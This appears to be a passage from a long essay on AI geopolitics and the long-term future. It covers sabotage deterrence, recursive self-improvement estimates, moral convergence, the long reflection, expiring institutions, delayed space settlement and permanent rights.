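Other countries might not wait for the leader to become that strong. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from cyber-attacks to strikes on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead insurmountable. They think the right measures could turn this urge to sabotage into a stable system of deterrence. If they are right, the leader could stop extending its lead for fear of sabotage.

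Rivals would first have to know that a dangerous project was under way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects could produce a decisive lead, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones. On average, they would flag 14 projects as dangerous, more than nine of them harmless. Sabotaging the wrong project could start a war. A speed-up from better software, without new data centres, would be particularly hard to see from outside.

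*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, objects that mutual sabotage doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. Wildeford also criticizes the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. This gives the leader a reason to hide its work and hurry. Sabotage could also help the leader if its better AI made it better at cyber-attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

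### How much AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI is to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which its progress keeps speeding up without any more researchers or chips. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In simplified form, their condition is

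*r* × *s* × 6.5 > 1.

Here *r* is the percentage improvement in training efficiency from 1% more research effort, and *s* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 comes from the effect of efficiency on the index, which rises about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues take *r* to be 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each additional point must then make research about 15% more productive.

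The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain. According to the paper, even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

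However, the result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the last eight points produced the whole fourfold gain, each was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that training efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

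Developers are using AI much more. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher spending roughly $600 a day on coding agents by late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. Neither figure measures discoveries, however. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 each, for computing and other costs, to speed up the training of a small language model. The AI agents made only small contributions to the process, which people had already optimised heavily.

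An acceleration might also stop early if AI improves only part of the process. If two parts of a process use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Shortages of data or of chips for experiments could also limit the acceleration, as could politics. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If the acceleration ended early, followers would have time to catch up.

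### Leads among companies and among countries

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the leading model at some point since 2024, and none had clearly left the others behind by September 2026. That counts against the prediction in Anthropic's pitch, although the later generations of models it mentioned have only begun to appear. These changes in the lead are weak evidence about the balance between the United States and China, because all three companies are American. An American company's lead might also give the US government little power if the company sold its best systems worldwide.

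Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by months. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and let anyone download it. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Comparisons of released models can miss a larger lead if a company keeps its best system to itself.

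How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI progresses. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put its growth at more than tenfold a year. In a 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that this growth rate would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, who are forecasters with strong track records, gave 8%. Davidson estimated how much a six-month lead would matter in a much faster intelligence explosion.

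| Growth in effective compute | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | About 3 times as much |
| A thousandfold a year, or triple the growth rate | About 32 times as much |
| Davidson's estimate for a very fast explosion | About a million times as much |

These figures compare effective compute, not military or economic power. A country with a millionfold advantage might still need two years to build enough robots and missile defences to dominate its rivals. Rivals only six months behind could have equally good AI long before it finished.

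## How much depends on who decides, and what to leave open

Who wins a decisive lead matters for the long run only if different winners would use it differently. Some people think they wouldn't. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. They believed that, under the right conditions, the dictator would discover what is truly valuable and come to want it.

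### Would reflection bring rulers together?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, rulers who began with different creeds might eventually find the same truths, and AI could help them. Bostrom has suggested that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are barely capable of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person will one day be able to run billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years of thought. AI advisers could also settle disputes that are really about facts. For instance, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently.

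History is also somewhat encouraging, since many societies have abandoned slavery and given women equal rights. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people judge this history by values they inherited from it. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, its heirs might now regard different changes as progress. Much past reform also happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do either, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers could likewise create digital minds that never complained, however badly people treated them.

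Present agreement may also be shallow. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. A civilisation with plenty of both would have to decide how to use them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss, which would horrify someone who thinks a good life consists in achieving one's aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

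Their main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the correct view may be so alien that people who learned it would not act on it, or would avoid learning it. If realism is false, nothing outside people's own preferences leads them to the same answer. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions and how much they were willing to change.

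The realist half of the dilemma is weaker. Abolitionists persuaded many people who had nothing to gain from ending slavery, so unwelcome moral arguments sometimes change behaviour. Whether the other half holds depends on how exact the agreement has to be.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that few futures would be "mostly great", which they define as achieving at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. One reason is that a future's value may be the product of many independent factors, such as population size and the treatment of digital minds. A civilisation that scored 80% on each of ten such factors would achieve 80% of the possible value if the factors were averaged, but only 11% if they were multiplied.

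This standard is demanding, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that some of its implications seem bizarre. It can favour a gamble between a very slim chance of the best future and extinction over a guarantee of an extraordinarily good future. People who reject that gamble may think that any rich, free and kind society would be nearly as good as possible. They would then have much less reason to care which of several decent groups won, but they would still have strong reason to fear a cruel one.

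### Trade between value systems

Groups that never agree on values could still each get most of what they want. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave billions of other galaxies to the minority. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a bargain is the most likely route to a mostly great future. It requires only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, to reach the right moral view and care about acting on it.

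AI could make such bargains easier by finding them and enforcing contracts between parties who don't trust each other. Some bargains wouldn't require dividing anything. For example, if one group valued bliss and another valued wisdom, they could create people who had both. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a compromise between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who want very different successors to replace us.

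Trade works poorly between groups that always want more of the same resources. Two religions that each want every galaxy devoted to their own god have little to offer each other, although their values may look very similar to an outsider. Great wealth could make this problem more common, because people who have satisfied their ordinary wants may turn to unlimited ones, such as collecting galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were altruistic, altruists would have about a tenth of the bargaining power in this group, assuming equal wealth.

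They don't expect wealth to make most people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, yet they give away only about $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of what they could spend without getting any poorer.

Threats could ruin the arrangement. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover handed over resources. If the victim gives in, good people lose influence to ruthless ones. If the victim refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the world contains suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake. MacAskill roughly estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness. At ten times the weight, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats would cancel about a tenth of the good the civilisation could otherwise do,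 and on views that give suffering a hundred times the weight, it would cancel all of that good.

A majority could also outlaw what a minority most values. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as the best goods money can buy.

When only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them with the right moral view to trade with the others. Suppose one person in a thousand holds that view. A ruling council of ten, chosen at random, has a 1% chance of including such a person, while an assembly of 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and the qualities that win absolute power may make the odds worse. Spreading power helps trade, but it also creates more parties who could make threats, so it is an improvement only if something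 prevents extortion.

### What this does to the stakes

The importance of who rules depends on how widely reflection would bring minds together.

| Who would converge after reflection | What depends on who rules |
|---|---|
| Humans, AI systems and aliens alike | Whether the ruler allows reflection and acts on the result |
| Humans with one another, but not with AI | Whether humans or AI systems rule |
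| Almost nobody | Nearly everything the ruler controls, for as long as the order lasts |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say many people hold the middle view, but the two of them find it less plausible than the other two views. They argue that shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to one narrow target. Something in the world itself would have to do that, such as better arguments for the correct view, and it should then lead AI systems there too. This reasoning again assumes a narrow target. If a good future requires only friendship, freedom and the absence of agony, human nature might be enough to lead people there, and an AI system might not share that nature.

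Even someone who firmly believes that reflection leads people to the same values should care who rules. Suppose there is a 50% chance that open-minded reflection would lead any ruler to the best values. If a dictator has a 20% chance of reflecting openly and acting on the result, he has a 10% chance of reaching the best values this way. A society with a 70% chance of doing so would have a 35% chance. MacAskill's claim that dictators can avoid hearing opposing arguments therefore matters most to people who are optimistic about moral truth.

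If nobody converges, each person seems to have a reason to seek as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people should mostly act as if convergence were broad, because they can do more good in that case. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplies it a hundredfold. If nobody converges, the extra power might raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what total power would achieve. If convergence is broad, the same person could do more good by slightly reducing the risk of extinction or improving how society makes decisions.

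The comparison is much less reassuring for people already close to supreme power. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, and a president or the head of a leading AI company might be able to do that. Their argument gives ordinary people a reason not to seek power, but the people whose restraint matters most would need a different reason.

### When waiting is worth the risk

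If nobody yet knows which values are best, delay has an obvious attraction. Suppose a decision made now has a 30% chance of being right, and one made later has a 60% chance. Let *q* be the chance of losing the option in the meantime, perhaps because somebody else seizes control. Waiting is better if

(1 − *q*) × 0.6 > 0.3,

so it is better unless *q* exceeds 50%.

The limit changes if losing the option is better or worse than making a wrong decision. If whoever took over would still have a 10% chance of deciding rightly, waiting would be worthwhile up to a 60% risk of losing the option. If losing it would instead lead to permanent tyranny, and we count a right decision as 1, a wrong one as 0 and tyranny as −1, the limit falls to about 19%. People who agree about the odds may therefore disagree about waiting because they fear different outcomes from losing the option.

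The length of the wait also matters. Suppose the chance of making the right decision starts at 30% and rises towards 60%, closing half of the remaining gap every ten years. A constant yearly risk of losing the choice then produces these results.

| Yearly chance of losing the choice | Best time to decide | Chance of a right decision then | Chance after waiting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | After about 2 years | 31% | 0.4% |
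| 1% | After about 20 years | 43% | 22% |
| 0.1% | After about 51 years | 56% | 54% |

With a yearly risk of 1%, waiting twenty years is much better than deciding at once, but waiting a century is worse. A society that wanted a very long period of reflection would first have to make itself very secure. In the original example, a wait of 10,000 years would break even only if the yearly risk were no higher than about 1 in 14,000, and a wait of a million years only if it were no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million. A political order would need the same yearly risk of 1 in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

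### The long reflection

Ord has proposed such a wait. In passages of *The Precipice* quoted in *What is existential security*, he sets out a three-phase strategy for humanity. First, people would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe and keep it low. Then, in the "long reflection", they would work out what they want. Only after that would they set about achieving humanity's full potential. Ord suggests the long reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

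Hanson argues against a long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Within a few decades, he says, many small choices add up to broad changes that are extremely hard to reverse. A government could ban a few dangerous technologies without stopping this process. Preventing all such change for centuries would require far more control over ordinary life, and Hanson thinks this would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static society devoted to discussing values, and many might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

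Other critics doubt that the reflection would achieve its purpose. Felix Stocker, whose *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* Hanson quotes, doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. He also asks why a society able to pursue philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that limits on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

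Ord's proposal is less sweeping than the one Hanson describes. He wants people to be confident about their broad aims before they take each bold step that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology. He guesses that a "bare minimum" of binding international rules could make the world safe. But somebody would still have to decide which steps count as irreversible, and if Hanson is right about small choices, the list would keep growing.

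A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* says the dispute is really about values, because Hanson has little interest in steering the future by what people care about today. That difference in values may explain his lack of enthusiasm, but it doesn't rebut his point about permanence, because people who do want humanity to reflect and then act would lose the most if the reflection never ended.

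### Viatopia and short pauses

MacAskill now prefers a broader goal, which he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one version of it. MacAskill thinks a society can prepare for an unknown destination, just as a teenager who hasn't chosen a career can see that a good education will keep options open. Such a society would want wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also want to keep many possible futures open and to have debates in which better arguments tend to win.

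He contrasts this with two other approaches. One is designing a utopia, but past utopias often look appalling to later generations. The other is fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when goals conflict. For instance, faster AI progress would cure diseases sooner but leave less time to prepare for AI's dangers. Viatopia may not give much guidance either. Nearly everyone can endorse wealth and good debate, but a list of good things does not determine how much wealth to give up for better debate.

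A society could delay in short steps, deciding after each one whether to continue, rather than commit to centuries of delay at the start. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that the country leading in AI could pause development for a month, then decide whether to extend the pause. The country could also invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and negotiate again. Each time they decided to continue, they would have better information and AI advice than before.

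This answers part of Hanson's objection, because he accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. It also fits the table above, in which the best time to stop depends on risks that nobody can measure in advance. But it works by the same process as MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", since a government that gains a month of security in order to reflect could use that month to secure another year in power. MacAskill also warns that the world might agree on a minimal set of norms that then become much more restrictive. The two processes differ in who may refuse the next extension, so outsiders would need a real veto from the first month.

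### Commitments that expire

One way to keep temporary arrangements temporary is to set an end date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after twenty years. If AI greatly sped up social and technological change, the limit could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years. He thinks end dates especially suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as what rights to give AI systems. He also warns that many of his proposals may be misguided or even harmful.

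His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964 and began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, which came into force in 1973. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated, and the final terms ended the American voting majority. A country that led an AGI project might be harder to bargain with when the terms came up for renewal, because by then it might no longer need its partners.

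In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. He chose that number because mortality tables suggested that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. He thought the power to repeal laws was no substitute for expiry, because factions and corrupt representatives can block repeal even when a majority wants it.

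Madison replied the following February. He thought that a government revised so often would lose the respect that institutions gain with age, and that each revision would stir up dangerous factions. If a government ended on a fixed date, the country might be left with none at all. Property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end. He also thought the dead could fairly bind the living in some ways. For example, later Americans benefited from independence, so they could reasonably inherit the debts that had paid for it. He argued that people tacitly consent to a law by leaving it in place.

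Advanced AI strengthens both Jefferson's argument and Madison's. Tacit consent means little if an AI army makes repeal impossible, so Jefferson's distinction between repeal and expiry matters much more. But Madison's gap between governments would be far more dangerous if a faction with superior AI could use it to take over. A fallback would reduce that danger. For example, an expired constitution could remain in force for one year while elected delegates, who could not extend the year, wrote a new one.

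An end date can also become a formality if the people who benefit from a power can renew it by themselves. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

### Delaying settlement and spreading power

Some choices can't expire, because nobody can recall a probe travelling close to the speed of light. MacAskill therefore suggests delaying both large-scale space settlement and the seizure of resources within the solar system. A new treaty could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow it only for science. The limits could take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks such clauses might meet little resistance today, because governments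 assume rapid settlement is very far off.

Delaying launches would put very little territory out of reach. Because space is expanding, a probe launched now at the speed of light could never reach galaxies more than roughly 16 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year a year. Waiting 10,000 years would therefore shrink the reachable volume by only about two millionths. The main drawback is the risk that somebody breaks the ban. A single secret launch could defeat it, so a ban that lasted for centuries would need worldwide monitoring, which is one of the things that could make a bad government hard to remove.

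Proposals to spread power face the same tension. Besides the safeguards against AI-enabled coups, MacAskill suggests that democratic allies of the United States build more data centres and take a larger role in making advanced chips, so that they could refuse to cooperate with an American government that tried to rule alone. But he also thinks a country or coalition with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment, while close rivals might feel forced to race. As a compromise, he suggests that several democracies hold the lead together, or that one country hold it with control shared among several companies and branches of government. Those sharing control would need to trust one another enough to stop together while staying independent enough to resist any member that tried to seize power.

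### Can an order stay open for ever?

All these measures can fail eventually, because even a small yearly chance of bad lock-in adds up over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore think some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever being locked in. They suggest an institution that can be changed only through endorsed sources of change, such as voting or reflection. They note that an institution able to defeat every revolution could still let people change it by voting.

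One objection is that choosing the endorsed sources is already a lock-in. To protect voting and reflection, the founders must decide who may vote and which methods of reasoning count as reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that different methods could lead to very different values. A society that listened only to calm, consistent argument might never hear an objection that its members felt but could not yet explain.

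But lock-in comes in degrees. A rule that excludes only permanent dictatorship closes off far fewer futures than a rule that imposes one religion. The founders could also let people amend the procedure itself, slowly and with broad support.

Slow amendment reduces the risk of disastrous changes but does not eliminate it. Suppose any fundamental change must win three votes held twenty years apart. A disastrous proposal with an independent 10% chance of winning each vote will pass all three only once in a thousand attempts, while a good proposal with a 90% chance each time will pass 73% of the time. But if somebody makes a disastrous attempt every fifty years, one will succeed about every 50,000 years. An order meant to last for millions of years would suffer many such disasters, and they would come much sooner if a persuasive AI system could sway all three votes.

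Most of these disasters could be reversed if voting continued. This suggests making only one rule permanent: no decision may take away the power to make later ones. Voters could then adopt a foolish creed but could not stop their grandchildren from dropping it. But even a community that had reflected for a million years and sincerely wanted to settle its values for good could never do so, and somebody would have to keep enough force in reserve to stop it.

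### Rights that should never be up for a vote

Some people want to make more than a procedure permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest we might want to enshrine basic human rights for a very long time. A permanent ban on torture would leave almost every worthwhile future open. It would also protect those who can't protect themselves, such as digital minds whose designers made them unable to object. If a future majority wanted to bring torture back, it would be much more likely to have gone wrong than to have discovered that torture is good, so keeping an open mind about a right like this has only a tiny benefit and could lead to enormous harm.

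People have been just as sure of rights that later generations found abhorrent. In early 1861, two-thirds of both houses of the United States Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war, and many slaveholders considered owning slaves a basic property right. Only a few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant, and the country abolished slavery in 1865. If the amendment had been ratified and an army of AI systems had been sworn to uphold the Constitution, slavery could have become permanent.

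A ban on torture limits what anyone may do to another person, while the Corwin Amendment would have protected some people's power over others. Rights to speak, vote and leave are closer to the torture ban, and they also help people notice and correct other mistakes. Permanent ownership of galaxies is closer to the Corwin Amendment, because it would give the first owners power over everyone born later.

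Even a ban on torture has to specify whom it protects, and the people who write it might leave out minds that nobody has yet imagined. They could let later generations add to the list of protected beings but never shorten it. That rule would be fairly safe for a ban on torture, since protecting too many beings would do little harm, but it would be dangerous for the right to vote. Anyone who could copy digital citizens by the billion might win every election from then on, and no one could remove the copies from the list of voters.
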